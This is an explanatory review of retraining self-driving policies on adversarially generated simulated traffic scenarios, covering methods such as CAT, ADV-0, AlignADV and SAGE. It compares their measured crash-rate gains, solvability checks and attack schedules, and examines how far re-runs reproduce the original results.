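# Retraining autonomous-driving models on adversarially generated scenarios: measured gains, repeated rounds and transfer to the road

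## Driving models, simulators and generated crashes

Adversarial training of driving models aims to make self-driving software crash less. A program takes a scene of simulated traffic, changes the movements of one or more other vehicles until the software fails, and uses that scene for further training. Many scenes start as recordings from real streets. Most published work is done entirely in simulators, and the target failure is usually a collision between two vehicles.

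The model being trained or tested drives the ego vehicle. This model is a driving policy, a learned rule that maps what the ego vehicle observes to steering, acceleration or a planned path. An adversarial scenario is a simulated traffic situation altered to make the policy likely to fail. The program that makes it is the generator, which papers also call the adversary or attacker.

### Why recordings hold so few crashes

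Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, cite a figure of one safety-critical situation per 30,000 miles of driving, or one per 1,000 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. By comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, use 500 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 75 minutes of traffic. They chose scenes with complex interactions between vehicles, but the ego vehicle still hits nobody when it repeats its recorded path through their 100 test scenes.

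A policy that copies human drivers therefore has almost no examples of how to get out of a near-collision. For policies that learn from rewards and penalties, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that dangerous runs are so rare that even a large penalty for failure barely changes the average reward, so a policy can score well and still handle those runs badly. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) observe in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* that better models fail less often, which leaves less material for the next improvement.

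### What a driving policy is

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy drives in a simulator and collects reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as *R = d − ηc*, where *d* is the progress towards the destination, *c* is 1 if the vehicle has hit something and 0 otherwise, and *η* sets the size of the collision penalty. Their policy takes as input the ego vehicle's speed, heading and steering, the direction of the next two checkpoints on the route, and the readings of 72 simulated laser beams that reach 50 metres. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. In their simulator's default settings, the penalty is 1 point for hitting another vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. A crash probably loses the policy more reward by ending the episode than through the 1-point penalty.

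Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert driver, without using a reward. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network that takes an observation and a goal location and returns four waypoints, the positions where the vehicle should be over the next moments. A separate controller turns the waypoints into throttle and steering. Training reduces the difference between these waypoints and the expert's. This objective has no term for collisions, so the policy avoids them only as well as the expert did, and only in situations that resemble the expert's.

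A planner is a policy that outputs a future path for a controller to follow. Rempe and colleagues use the word more broadly, for everything after perception: predicting what others will do, choosing a path and following it. Their planner receives the exact positions of all other vehicles as input. They note that practical systems in 2022 still mostly used hand-written rules for these steps. An end-to-end model starts from raw sensor data, such as camera images or LiDAR (laser range measurements), so it can also crash because it failed to detect something. TransFuser, one of the two models that Hanselmann and colleagues attack, uses a front camera image and LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues use "end-to-end" more loosely, for a policy that receives only the 72 beams in their experiments and never an image.

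### Replay, reaction and loops

Once the ego vehicle departs from the recording, the simulator needs a rule for how other road users move. The simplest is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the policy brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind will run into it, and the test counts a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented. Reactive traffic avoids this by using a model to control the other vehicles, so that they brake and yield. Rempe and colleagues consider replay insufficient for testing planners because what other drivers do depends heavily on what the ego vehicle does.

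Closed-loop and open-loop describe whether the policy gets to respond. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, and it observes the result and acts again. An open-loop test takes the policy's output once and checks it against motion fixed in advance. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) uses an open-loop test in which the system receives one second of LiDAR data and returns a five-second plan, which the vehicle follows to the end without revising it. The rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues runs closed-loop and re-plans five times a second. They found that cut-ins cause collisions much more often for a vehicle that only repeats its recorded path than for this planner, which can react.

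The two distinctions are separate, since a test can be closed-loop for the ego vehicle while all other road users replay preset paths. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the policy reacts at every step, while the attacking car follows the path the generator prepared.

Crash rate and route completion are common measurements. Crash rate is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle collides, not the number of crashes per mile. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the vehicle covers. Researchers report both because a policy can achieve a low crash rate by hardly moving.

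### Datasets, simulators and benchmarks

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a public collection of traffic recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. It includes road maps and the tracks of the vehicles around the recording car. In the scenes that Zhang and colleagues use, one road user is labeled the "object of interest" for the ego vehicle, and they make that road user the attacker.

MetaDrive is a lightweight open-source simulator that can load such recordings and let a policy drive in them. Each run needs little computation, which matters because reinforcement learning takes millions of steps.

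CARLA, also open-source, has a graphics engine that renders camera images and LiDAR, so researchers can run end-to-end models in it. Hanselmann and colleagues criticize its background traffic for following naive rules, and users typically script dangerous situations by hand. Xu and colleagues built the SafeBench test platform on CARLA, using eight types of pre-crash situation from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, including unprotected left turns and red-light running.

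nuScenes is a dataset of 20-second clips from real driving, with the positions of road users annotated twice a second. Rempe and colleagues cut it into eight-second scenes and note that it contains no collisions.

NeuroNCAP, a benchmark from 2024, starts from nuScenes recordings and uses a neural rendering model to generate camera views from positions the recording car never occupied. This allows closed-loop tests of camera-based models on nearly photographic images. Its scenarios follow the European consumer crash-test programme Euro NCAP and put a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the ego vehicle's path.

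### One intersection, altered

A nine-second recording of the sort that Zhang and colleagues alter might show the ego vehicle approaching an intersection as another car turns ahead of it. The other car never crosses the ego vehicle's path, and both drive on without incident.

The generator keeps the first second of the other car's path and rewrites the remaining eight. A motion-prediction model trained on ordinary traffic proposes 32 paths the car might take, each with a probability. This model, called the traffic prior, keeps the attack plausible. Without it, the generator could cause a collision simply by making the car swerve across the verge. The generator then compares the 32 paths with the policy's recent runs through the scene and picks one that is plausible and likely to end in a collision. In the new scene, the car cuts in front of the ego vehicle.

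After the simulator resets, the policy drives the altered scene and crashes. It receives a low reward for the episode, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy away from the actions that led to the crash. When the scene comes up again, the policy may brake sooner, and the generator, which now works from different recent runs, may produce a different path. In Zhang and colleagues' before-and-after examples, the retrained policy keeps its distance from a car making an unprotected left turn at an intersection, and it yields and changes lane ahead of time when another car suddenly cuts in.

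Retraining on generated crashes assumes that the crashes were avoidable. A scenario is solvable if at least one possible driving policy avoids the crash, and a policy has nothing to learn from a scenario in which several cars box in the ego vehicle from all sides. Imitation learning also requires a demonstration of how to avoid the crash, because the crash itself gives the policy nothing to copy. Hanselmann and colleagues run a rule-based expert with privileged access to the true state of the traffic on each scenario. They keep only the scenarios in which the expert finds a safe way through, and use its driving as training data.

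### From pushing robots to steering traffic

The idea comes from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues aimed to train simulated robots that could still perform their tasks when friction or mass changed. They trained two policies against each other. The protagonist performs a task such as walking, while the adversary pushes at its body or feet, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The two take turns learning while the other stays fixed. They argue that the adversary has to keep learning, because the protagonist could otherwise learn its particular pushes. On four simulated bodies, the protagonists ended with a higher average reward than policies from ordinary training, even when tested without an adversary. They also warn that an adversary with too much force makes learning unstable.

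Ma and colleagues applied the method to driving on a very small scale. One car keeps or changes lane on an endless straight road with no other vehicles, and the adversary disturbs the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. Leaving the road counts as a collision. Most of the adversarial versions were both less safe and less efficient than ordinary training. The adversary tended to disturb at full strength constantly, and the driving policy became timid, failed early and never recovered, or learned to cope with little besides full-strength disturbances. The only version that did well gave the adversary a bonus for limiting its disturbances and trained each side against the average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest form. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still lists a known weakness in the approach of Pinto and colleagues: the adversary can learn faster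 than the protagonist and destabilise training.

In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained other cars to make a rule-based driver fail in the simulator AirSim. The driver failed in 3.4% of episodes with one ordinary car and in 78.1% with one adversarial car. An adversary rewarded only for the attack raised this to 98.0%, but it wrecked itself just as often, which made it no use for improving a driver. Wachi therefore also rewarded the adversary for keeping to its lane and arriving on time, and its own failure rate stayed at 2.8%. In one example, it caused the rule-based driver to hit a rock without touching anything itself. The method was used only to find failures, and the rule-based driver was not retrained on them.

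Wang and colleagues did train on adversarially generated scenes. They altered recorded traffic and edited the LiDAR data to match, removing a car from its old position, filling in the gap behind it, inserting it at its new position and deleting whatever it now hides. The resulting crashes can therefore come from perception as well as planning, and one example involves two pedestrians the system could not see. Retraining a system called P3 cut its collision rate on adversarial scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. In the same experiment, extra training on difficult recorded scenes alone cut the rate to 21.1%, so about three quarters of the improvement was available without an adversary.

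STRIVE, a 2022 method from Rempe and colleagues, searches for crashes inside a learned model of traffic and penalises unlikely behaviour. It then looks for an escape path and discards the scenario if it finds none. Attacks on the team's rule-based planner raised its collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4%, and 86.8% of those collisions had a solution. The team then searched for better planner settings rather than retraining a neural network. When the search included adversarial scenarios, the collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on held-out challenging scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on regular ones. Adding a second group of settings, used only when a learned classifier labelled the situation dangerous, removed the harm to regular driving and kept most of the gain. Many of the remaining crashes could not be prevented by any setting because the planner could not change lanes.

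KING, from Hanselmann and colleagues, attacks imitation-learning policies in CARLA. It uses a simple model of vehicle motion to calculate how small changes in another car's steering or throttle would shift that car's path, then uses these gradients to adjust the controls towards a collision. This succeeded 20% more often than trial-and-error search. Hanselmann and colleagues then fine-tuned a policy on examples of an expert avoiding the generated collisions, and it collided less in both new KING scenarios and CARLA's hand-written ones.

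These projects generated their scenarios before training. Zhang and colleagues instead generated them during training, so that the attacks adapt to the policy as it changes.

### Three questions

The gain from training on adversarial scenarios is the fall in crash rate compared with the same policy trained without them, on the same test. The gain counts for more if the test includes attacks from a generator not used in training, and if ordinary driving does not get worse.

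A round consists of generating attacks on the current policy and then retraining the policy on them. After a round, the old attacks may fail, but the generator can search for new ones. Further rounds might reduce failures towards zero, stop helping, or replace old weaknesses with new ones. Ma and colleagues found that this adversarial training can also leave a policy worse than it was at the start.

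A lower collision rate on adversarial scenes does not necessarily mean a lower failure rate on the road. A generator picks scenes because they end in crashes, whereas the real-world rate is failures per mile or per encounter in the traffic a vehicle actually meets. When Wang and colleagues retrained P3, its collision rate fell by 45% on adversarial scenes but by only 14% on the original recorded scenes, from 8.5% to 7.3%. Even the tests on recorded scenes were open-loop and run in a simulator.

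## How adversarial scenarios are made and used in training

Most recent methods start from the same objective. Zhang and colleagues, whose method is CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), write it as

*max over π, min over f ∈ F, of J(π, f)*

Here *π* is the driving policy, and *f* is the rule that determines how the scene changes from one moment to the next, including what the other vehicles do. *J* is the expected return, which is the total reward the policy collects in an average episode. The inner minimum finds the traffic that gives a policy its lowest expected return, and the outer maximum finds the policy for which that lowest return is highest. The set *F* restricts the attacks to realistic traffic. Without that restriction, the worst traffic would be a car that rams the ego vehicle wherever it goes. Every policy would then do about equally badly, so the maximum would do little to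 identify good driving.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces the ADV-0 method, gives two reasons why the problem cannot be solved directly. First, physics simulators are usually not differentiable. They output what happened, but not how the return would have changed if another car had steered slightly more to the left, and passing such information back through every step of a long episode is hard in any case. Second, training two players against each other tends to be unstable, and the attacker may settle on a single unrealistic attack. KING avoids the first problem by using a simple model of vehicle motion. Zhang and colleagues object that KING also has to run the policy forward and pass gradients back through the vehicles' motion, which many reinforcement-learning set-ups do not allow.

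In practice, researchers use an approximation that alternates between attack and training. The methods differ in the attacker's objective, which traffic it may use, and how often it attacks.

### CAT: 32 paths against five runs

Zhang and colleagues first replace the search for the scenario with the lowest return with a search for the scenario most likely to cause a collision. Their proof that the two are equivalent assumes that the policy always heads for its destination and that any collision ends the episode, so that a crash is the only way to lose much reward. This is only roughly true of their simulator, where the penalty for leaving the road is ten times the penalty for hitting a vehicle. Forcing the ego vehicle off the road could therefore lower the return more than a collision would, but CAT does not search for scenarios that do this.

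They then use Bayes' rule to split the problem. Given that a collision happens, the probability of a particular pair of paths is proportional to

*P(opponent's path | first second) × P(ego path | opponent's path, first second) × P(collision | both paths)*

The first factor is the traffic prior, the second is an estimate of what the ego vehicle will do, and the third is the collision likelihood. This split assumes that only the ego vehicle reacts to the other, so the opponent's whole path is fixed in advance.

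1. The program draws one of the 400 training scenes at random.
2. DenseTNT, the motion-prediction network that serves as the traffic prior, proposes 32 paths for the opponent. The probability of each path is the one that DenseTNT gives to its end point.
3. The program retrieves the policy's last five runs through the same scene. Each run has a weight that reflects how probable the policy's actions were.
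4. It lays each of the 32 paths over each of the five runs and checks whether the outlines of the two vehicles ever overlap. If they first overlap at step *k*, the pair scores 0.99 to the power *k*, and otherwise it scores zero.
5. For each path, it adds up the weighted scores over the five runs and multiplies the sum by the path's probability. The path with the highest result becomes the attack.
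6. The policy drives the altered scene. The new run goes into the store, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

The factor of 0.99 allows for the traffic model's predictions becoming less certain further into the future. At ten steps a second, a collision after one second is weighted 0.90 and one after eight seconds 0.45, so the rule also favours early crashes.

Step 3 matters because a half-trained policy does not drive like a human. A ready-made predictor could supply the ego vehicle's path instead, but it would predict what a human driver does. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack built on one such predictor, M2I. The policy under attack crashed in 14% of test scenes with unaltered traffic, 19% under the M2I attack, and 69% under CAT with five stored runs.

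The formula depends on how the ego vehicle would respond to each candidate path, but step 4 approximates those responses with the same five stored runs for all 32 paths. A path that the policy would easily avoid can therefore score well, and the error appears only when the policy drives the scene.

In a made-up example, CAT scores three candidates against five equally weighted stored runs. An abrupt cut-in has a probability of 5% and hits all five runs after three seconds. A slower merge has a probability of 10% and hits four of the five, also after three seconds. Driving straight on has a probability of 85% and hits none. The cut-in scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.74 = 0.037, the merge scores 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.059, and driving straight on scores zero, so CAT chooses the merge.

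The traffic prior therefore only helps CAT choose among paths that collide. A path that misses scores zero however ordinary it is, so if the cut-in were the only colliding path of the three, CAT would choose it even at a probability of one in a thousand. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CAT for sometimes producing vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach the ego vehicle. This scoring may be part of the reason.

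CAT also uses only one attacker per scene, and steers the other vehicles just to keep them from hitting each other. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that most accidents involve two road users. The attackers are all vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists would need a different prediction model.

### What a few seconds per scene made possible

CAT takes 0.66 seconds to generate a scenario when it uses one stored run and 3.34 seconds when it uses five. In the same comparison, STRIVE took 153 seconds on average. Despite being faster, CAT with five stored runs caused a crash in 69% of scenes against the pre-trained policy, compared with 66% for STRIVE, and in 86% against a rule-based car-following driver, compared with 82%. However, unlike CAT, the full STRIVE method also looks for an escape path after each attack.

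On-the-fly training, which generates new attacks on the current policy throughout, is practical only if generation is fast enough. Otherwise, a team is limited to fixed-pool training, with scenarios made once beforehand. In later work in the same simulator, each policy trains for a million steps in episodes of at most 90 steps, or at least 11,000 episodes. If every episode needed a new attack, generating them would take about 10 hours at 3.34 seconds each and almost 20 days at 153 seconds each. Diffusion models generate realistic and controllable traffic, but Nie and colleagues rule them out for on-the-fly training because they build each scenario by removing noise over many passes, which takes too long.

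Zhang and colleagues compared training on a fixed pool of adversarial scenarios with training on scenarios generated during training. For the fixed pool, they aimed the attacks at the human driver's recorded path because there was no trained policy yet to target. The policy trained on this pool crashed more often than the one trained on scenarios generated during training.

An attack's success rate depends as much on the policy under attack as on the generator. With one stored run, CAT caused crashes in 62% of scenes against Zhang and colleagues' pre-trained policy, but in only 30% against the policy Nie and colleagues trained. Nie and colleagues used the same simulator and prediction network, with a filtered set of scenes.

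### ADV-0: an attack on the whole return

ADV-0 starts from two objections to generators like CAT's. First, the policy earns reward for progress and comfort as well as safety, while the attacker searches only for collisions. The attacker therefore misses failures such as leaving the road, and the policy may learn to avoid a few types of collision while staying weak elsewhere. Second, a fixed generator becomes less effective as the policy improves, because the paths that still make the policy fail become rarer, and a generator trained on ordinary traffic hardly ever generates them.

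To meet the first objection, the attacker in ADV-0 minimises the ego vehicle's whole return. It looks for a probability distribution *q* over the opponent's paths *Y* that maximises

*E[−J(π, Y)] − τ · KL(q ‖ p)*

Here *p* is the traffic prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved away from *p*, and the temperature *τ* sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives the solution

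*q(Y) = p(Y) · exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A path gets a high probability if it is reasonably common in ordinary traffic and the policy does badly against it.

Computing *Z* would require the return for every possible path. ADV-0 instead has its generator propose a limited number of candidate paths, estimates each one's return, and draws one with probability proportional to exp(−return/*τ*). This formula omits the prior because the prior already influences which paths the generator proposes.

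Simulating every candidate would be too slow, so ADV-0 also stores the policy's recent runs through each scene. It estimates the policy's return against a candidate by using a quick geometric calculation of progress and collisions for each stored run, then averaging the results. When the researchers checked this estimate against 12,800 full simulations, it put two candidates in the right order 80% of the time. The attacks it selected left the policy with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the attacks that full simulation would have selected, so the shortcut makes the attacker slightly weaker. The estimate takes the ego vehicle's path as given, as CAT does, so it probably underrates attacks that work by making the policy hesitate. ADV-0 still found some of these, including scenes in which the policy stalled at an intersection.

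The three candidates from the CAT example also show what the temperature does. Suppose a run without a crash returns 1 and a crash after three seconds returns 0.3. The average return over the five stored runs is then 0.3 for the cut-in, 0.44 for the merge and 1 for driving straight on.

| Opponent's path | Prior probability | Stored runs hit | CAT score | Estimated return | Chance of being drawn, temperature 0.1 | Chance of being drawn, temperature 5 |
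| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt cut-in | 5% | 5 of 5 | 0.037 | 0.30 | 80% | 35% |
| Slower merge | 10% | 4 of 5 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 20% | 34% |
| Straight on | 85% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 1.00 | under 0.1% | 31% |

At a temperature of 0.1, most episodes use the cut-in, some use the merge, and almost none are harmless. At a temperature of 5, sampling is close to random, and nearly a third of the episodes contain no attack. As the temperature approaches zero, every episode uses the cut-in. ADV-0 favours the cut-in where CAT chose the merge, because ADV-0 ignores a path's prior probability once the path is among the candidates.

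In the temperature tests of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, training worked best at 0.1 and worse both near zero and at 5. Near zero, the attacker always picks the worst case, which may overwhelm the policy early in training. At 5, the attacker no longer finds weaknesses reliably, so training amounts to randomly varying the traffic. The value of 0.1 may not suit other systems, because the effect of a temperature depends on the units of the return. If every reward were ten times as large, the same behaviour would need a temperature of 1.

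The second objection, that a fixed generator falls behind, requires changing the generator itself. ADV-0 does this with preference learning, a technique from the training of language models. The current generator proposes several paths for a scene, and the program estimates the return of each against the policy's latest runs. It then forms pairs in which the path with the lower return is the preferred one. It keeps a pair only if the two returns differ by a set margin and the two paths lie far enough apart on the map, since the estimates are too noisy to rank near-identical attacks. The loss for a pair is

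*−log σ( τ · ( log g(w)/g₀(w) − log g(l)/g₀(l) ) )*

Here *w* is the preferred, more damaging path and *l* is the milder one. *g* and *g₀* are a path's probabilities under the current generator and under a frozen copy of the original, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the generator makes the damaging path more likely relative to the milder one. Measuring both paths against the frozen copy also discourages the generator from drifting far from ordinary traffic.

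After the update, the generator stays fixed while the policy trains against it with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Then the two swap roles again. Convergence has been proved only for an idealised form of this alternation.

The resulting attacks are somewhat stronger than CAT's. Against trained reinforcement-learning policies, ADV-0 caused collisions in 40.7% of scenes, compared with 36.8% for CAT. A hand-written heuristic attack in the same comparison caused collisions in 69.6% of scenes and reduced the policy's return much further. Keeping attacks close to a traffic prior makes them considerably weaker, which is worthwhile only if no real driver would carry out the strongest ones.

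### Scenarios that some driver could survive

A path can be plausible for the opponent and still leave the ego vehicle no way out, as when a car in the next lane swerves straight into its side. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that such scenes do harm in training. If the return is equally bad whatever the policy does, the learning algorithm cannot tell better actions from worse ones, and the policy may become excessively cautious. Their method, AlignADV, therefore adds a condition to the attacker's problem:

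*minimise J(π, φ) over scenarios φ, subject to: max over π′ of J(π′, φ) ≥ δ*

The scenario must be as bad as possible for the current policy *π* but still solvable, meaning that some policy *π′* can reach at least a minimum safe return *δ* in it.

Nobody can try all possible policies, so Mei and colleagues use a single rule-based expert instead. The expert looks up where every other vehicle will be over the next moments, predicts its own path, and checks whether they overlap. It brakes hard if it expects a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a vehicle is closing in from behind and the road ahead is clear. A candidate scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route, so standing still is not enough.

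This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert steers along its lane and responds to danger only by changing speed, so it will fail a scene in which the only escape is to swerve. The test then labels the scene unsolvable, although a better driver would survive it. The expert also reads the other vehicles' true future positions from the simulator, so it may brake for a car that has given no sign of turning yet. The scene then passes, although a policy that relies on sensors would have had no reason to brake. That scene is technically solvable, since a policy could happen to brake at that moment, but it is unclear what the policy in training can learn from it.

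Mei and colleagues use the labels to retrain the generator by direct preference optimisation, with the same form of loss as ADV-0's update. In AlignADV, however, the preferred path is the one that the expert survives, rather than the one that hurts the current policy more. For each scene, they sample pairs of one solvable and one unsolvable path. They leave out scenes in which all 32 candidates are solvable. If no candidate is solvable, they prefer the path that lets the expert complete more of the route, provided the difference exceeds two percentage points. They do all of this once, before the driving policy starts to train. During training, they use CAT's three-factor product to choose the attack from the retrained generator's proposals.

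Retraining cut the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20 and raised the solvability rate from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenes stayed about as tight as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds in both cases. The percentages fit a total of 15,360 candidates, or 32 for each of 480 scenes, so they appear to cover every path the generator proposed, not only the ones it would use as attacks. Many of these paths probably never threaten the ego vehicle, which makes them trivially solvable. Among the attacks that CAT's product would select, the unsolvable share before retraining could have been well above 4%. For comparison, about 13% of the collisions that STRIVE caused had no solution. Policies trained on the filtered scenarios crashed less than policies trained with CAT.

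Nie and colleagues address a different defect, paths that leave the road or run through a parked car. Their generator, SAGE, also learns from preferences, but these always favor a path that stays on the road and hits no other traffic on the way over one that does not, however dangerous the second path is for the ego vehicle. Aggression and realism count only when both paths meet these conditions. Nearly 90% of the paths SAGE generated under this rule were valid. When the team removed the rule, the generator learned to take off-road shortcuts to its target.

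The rule lowers the crash rate when the ego vehicle cannot react and only replays its recorded path. In that setting, SAGE at its most aggressive causes a crash in 76% of scenes, compared with 95% for CAT. Against a trained policy, the rates are nearly equal, at 28% for SAGE and 30% for CAT, while SAGE's penalty for crossing road lines is still only about a fifth of CAT's. Much of the extra success of CAT's wilder paths seems to have come from hitting a vehicle that was not trying to avoid a crash.

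### How hard to attack, and how often

Early in training, a policy can barely follow a lane and learns little from constant attacks. Ma and colleagues saw this with their full-strength adversary, and the temperature results for ADV-0 suggest the same. Nie and colleagues therefore make attacks stronger and more frequent as training proceeds.

To control the strength, they train two versions of the SAGE generator from the same starting network. One puts a weight of 0.9 on aggression and 0.1 on realism, and the other reverses the two. They then mix the networks' parameters directly:

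*θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ(realistic) + λ · θ(aggressive)*

Setting *λ* to 0 gives the realistic generator, and setting it to 1 gives the aggressive one. Values in between give intermediate behaviour without further training. In one example, the same car changes from keeping its lane to cutting in sharply as *λ* rises. Mixing the two generators' parameters also gave a better trade-off between aggression and realism than mixing their output paths.

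During policy training, the weight on aggression rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The chance that an episode contains an attack rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point. The remaining episodes use ordinary recorded traffic, which should stop the policy from forgetting how to drive when nobody is attacking it. The schedule follows the number of training steps, so a policy that learns slowly gets the hard scenes at the same time as one that learns fast. Nie and colleagues list an automatic adjustment as future work.

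AlignADV has a similar timetable for frequency, with the chance of generating a new attack rising from zero to 90% by halfway through training. Its choice of scenes, however, depends on the policy. Every 25,000 steps, a separate network predicts how likely the current policy is to get through each scene in the library, which holds the original recordings and up to five attacked versions of each. The chance of drawing a scene is proportional to one minus its predicted success rate. If three scenes have predicted success rates of 95%, 60% and 10%, the policy will meet them about 4%, 30% and 67% of the time.

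The prediction has to take little compute, because its purpose is to avoid driving every scene. Mei and colleagues first record the policy's steering and acceleration commands in 149 standard situations, some typical and some close to a collision, and call the resulting list its behavioural fingerprint. The network combines this with 20 moments from an earlier run through the scene, the actions that the current policy would take at those moments, and several estimates of how good those actions are. It predicts success or failure correctly in 73% of cases, and in the tenth of cases that it rated most likely to fail, the policy failed 88.5% of the time.

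The solvability check matters more when scenes are drawn by predicted failure. An unsolvable scene has a predicted success near zero however long the policy trains, so this rule would keep drawing it more often than almost any other. The rule would also keep drawing scenes that only the clairvoyant expert can survive, which the solvability check does not remove.

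## How far crash rates fall, and what happens to ordinary driving

With CAT, Zhang and colleagues cut the crash rate on attacked test scenes from 43.3% to 28.2%, a fall of 15.2 percentage points, or 35% of the starting rate. On the same scenes with ordinary recorded traffic, the rate fell from 19.9% to 13.4%, which is 6.5 points or 32%. The relative gains are nearly equal, but the absolute gain is more than twice as large on the attacked scenes because the policy trained without attacks crashed more than twice as often there as in ordinary traffic.

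The baseline here is a policy trained only on recorded traffic. Some papers instead compare with an older adversarial method or with the same model before fine-tuning, and those comparisons measure different things. Any crash rate also has to be read alongside route completion.

### CAT's training experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained four policies from scratch on their 400 training scenes, all with TD3, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous controls such as steering. The first policy trained only on recorded traffic. The second trained on attacks generated by a simple rule that bends the opponent's path so that it overlaps the ego vehicle's route. The third trained on a fixed pool of CAT attacks, and the fourth on CAT attacks generated on the fly. They then ran each policy on the 100 test scenes, once with recorded traffic and once under CAT attacks.

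| Training | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed pool | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT on the fly | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

On both tests, the fixed pool gave about two fifths of the gain from on-the-fly generation. The gap may come from attacking the policy as it learns, but it may also come from the choice of target, because the fixed pool was aimed at the human driver's recorded path. The experiment did not include a fixed pool aimed at an already trained policy, which would have shown which difference matters. The paper also prints the same route completion under attack for the fixed pool as for recorded traffic, identical to the second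 decimal and with the same spread, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

The generator aims each attack at an earlier run by the policy being tested, so the 43.3% and the 28.2% come from different attacks on the same 100 recordings. If every policy faced attacks aimed at the baseline policy, one that merely drove a little slower would reach many of the collision points late and score well. Aiming at each policy separately makes such accidental gains less likely, but the crash rate then depends on the generator's aim as well as on the policy's driving. At test time the generator has only one stored run to work from, so it will probably miss more often against a policy whose driving varies from run to run, which would lower that policy's measured crash rate.

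A hundred scenes is also a small test. If a policy crashes in 28% of them, the standard error is

*√(0.28 × 0.72 / 100) = 0.045*

or 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues print a spread of only 1.6 points for this result. That figure presumably describes the variation between repeated runs on the same hundred scenes, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenes.

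The difference between the two policies' crash rates is somewhat more reliable than either rate alone, because both policies drive the same recordings. Under attack, the difference is 15.2 points. Its standard error would be 6.7 points if the two policies' crashes were independent, and 3.6 points if the CAT policy crashed only in scenes where the baseline also crashed. Either way, the gain under attack is hard to attribute to chance. The gain in ordinary traffic is less certain. It amounts to six or seven fewer crashes in 100 scenes, which is 1.2 standard errors under the first assumption and 2.6 under the second.

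### The same method in other hands

Two later papers repeated CAT training as a baseline for their own methods, and both reported smaller gains. Mei and colleagues, who developed AlignADV, used TD3 with 382 training scenes and 98 test scenes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the paper on ADV-0, used six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including TD3.

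| Experiment with CAT | Crash rate, attacked | Relative fall | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Relative fall | Route completion, ordinary traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, TD3 | 43.3% → 28.2% | 35% | 19.9% → 13.4% | 32% | 72.9% → 72.5% |
| Re-run for AlignADV, TD3 | 40.3% → 35.8% | 11% | 18.7% → 16.0% | 14% | 73.7% → 75.7% |
| Re-run for ADV-0, mean of six algorithms | 36.8% → 31.3% | 15% | 20.9% → 18.3% | 12% | 69.2% → 72.0% |
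| Re-run for ADV-0, TD3 only | 45.5% → 34.3% | 25% | 21.0% → 16.0% | 24% | 72.7% → 75.5% |

The learning algorithm explains part of the gap. In the ADV-0 re-run, TD3 gained more from CAT than any of the other five algorithms. SAC's crash rate under attack fell by only 7%. With GRPO, the crash rate in ordinary traffic rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.7%, which is well within the spread between runs. TD3 also had the highest crash rate under attack before adversarial training, so it had the most room to improve.

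But the algorithm cannot be the whole explanation, because the AlignADV re-run also used TD3 and had the smallest gain under attack. Training time may also matter. Zhang and colleagues list "10E6" training steps, which literally means ten million, though some people use it to mean one million. Both re-runs stopped at about one million. In the AlignADV re-run, CAT's crash rate in ordinary traffic first fell below 16% after 950,000 steps, which suggests the policy was still improving when training ended.

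The test scenes also differ, because the AlignADV experiments draw on 480 recordings and the original used 500. With about a hundred scenes in each test set, this alone can change the results considerably. The CAT policy crashed in 28.2% of attacked scenes in one experiment and 35.8% in the other, but for two separate samples of this size, that 7.6-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors.

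Both re-runs come from teams presenting a rival method, and a team usually spends more effort tuning its own method than the baseline. The two re-runs are also not independent of each other, since Wei Ma and Jian Sun co-wrote both papers. On the other hand, the original figures come from the people who invented CAT, who had a strong incentive to get the best results from it.

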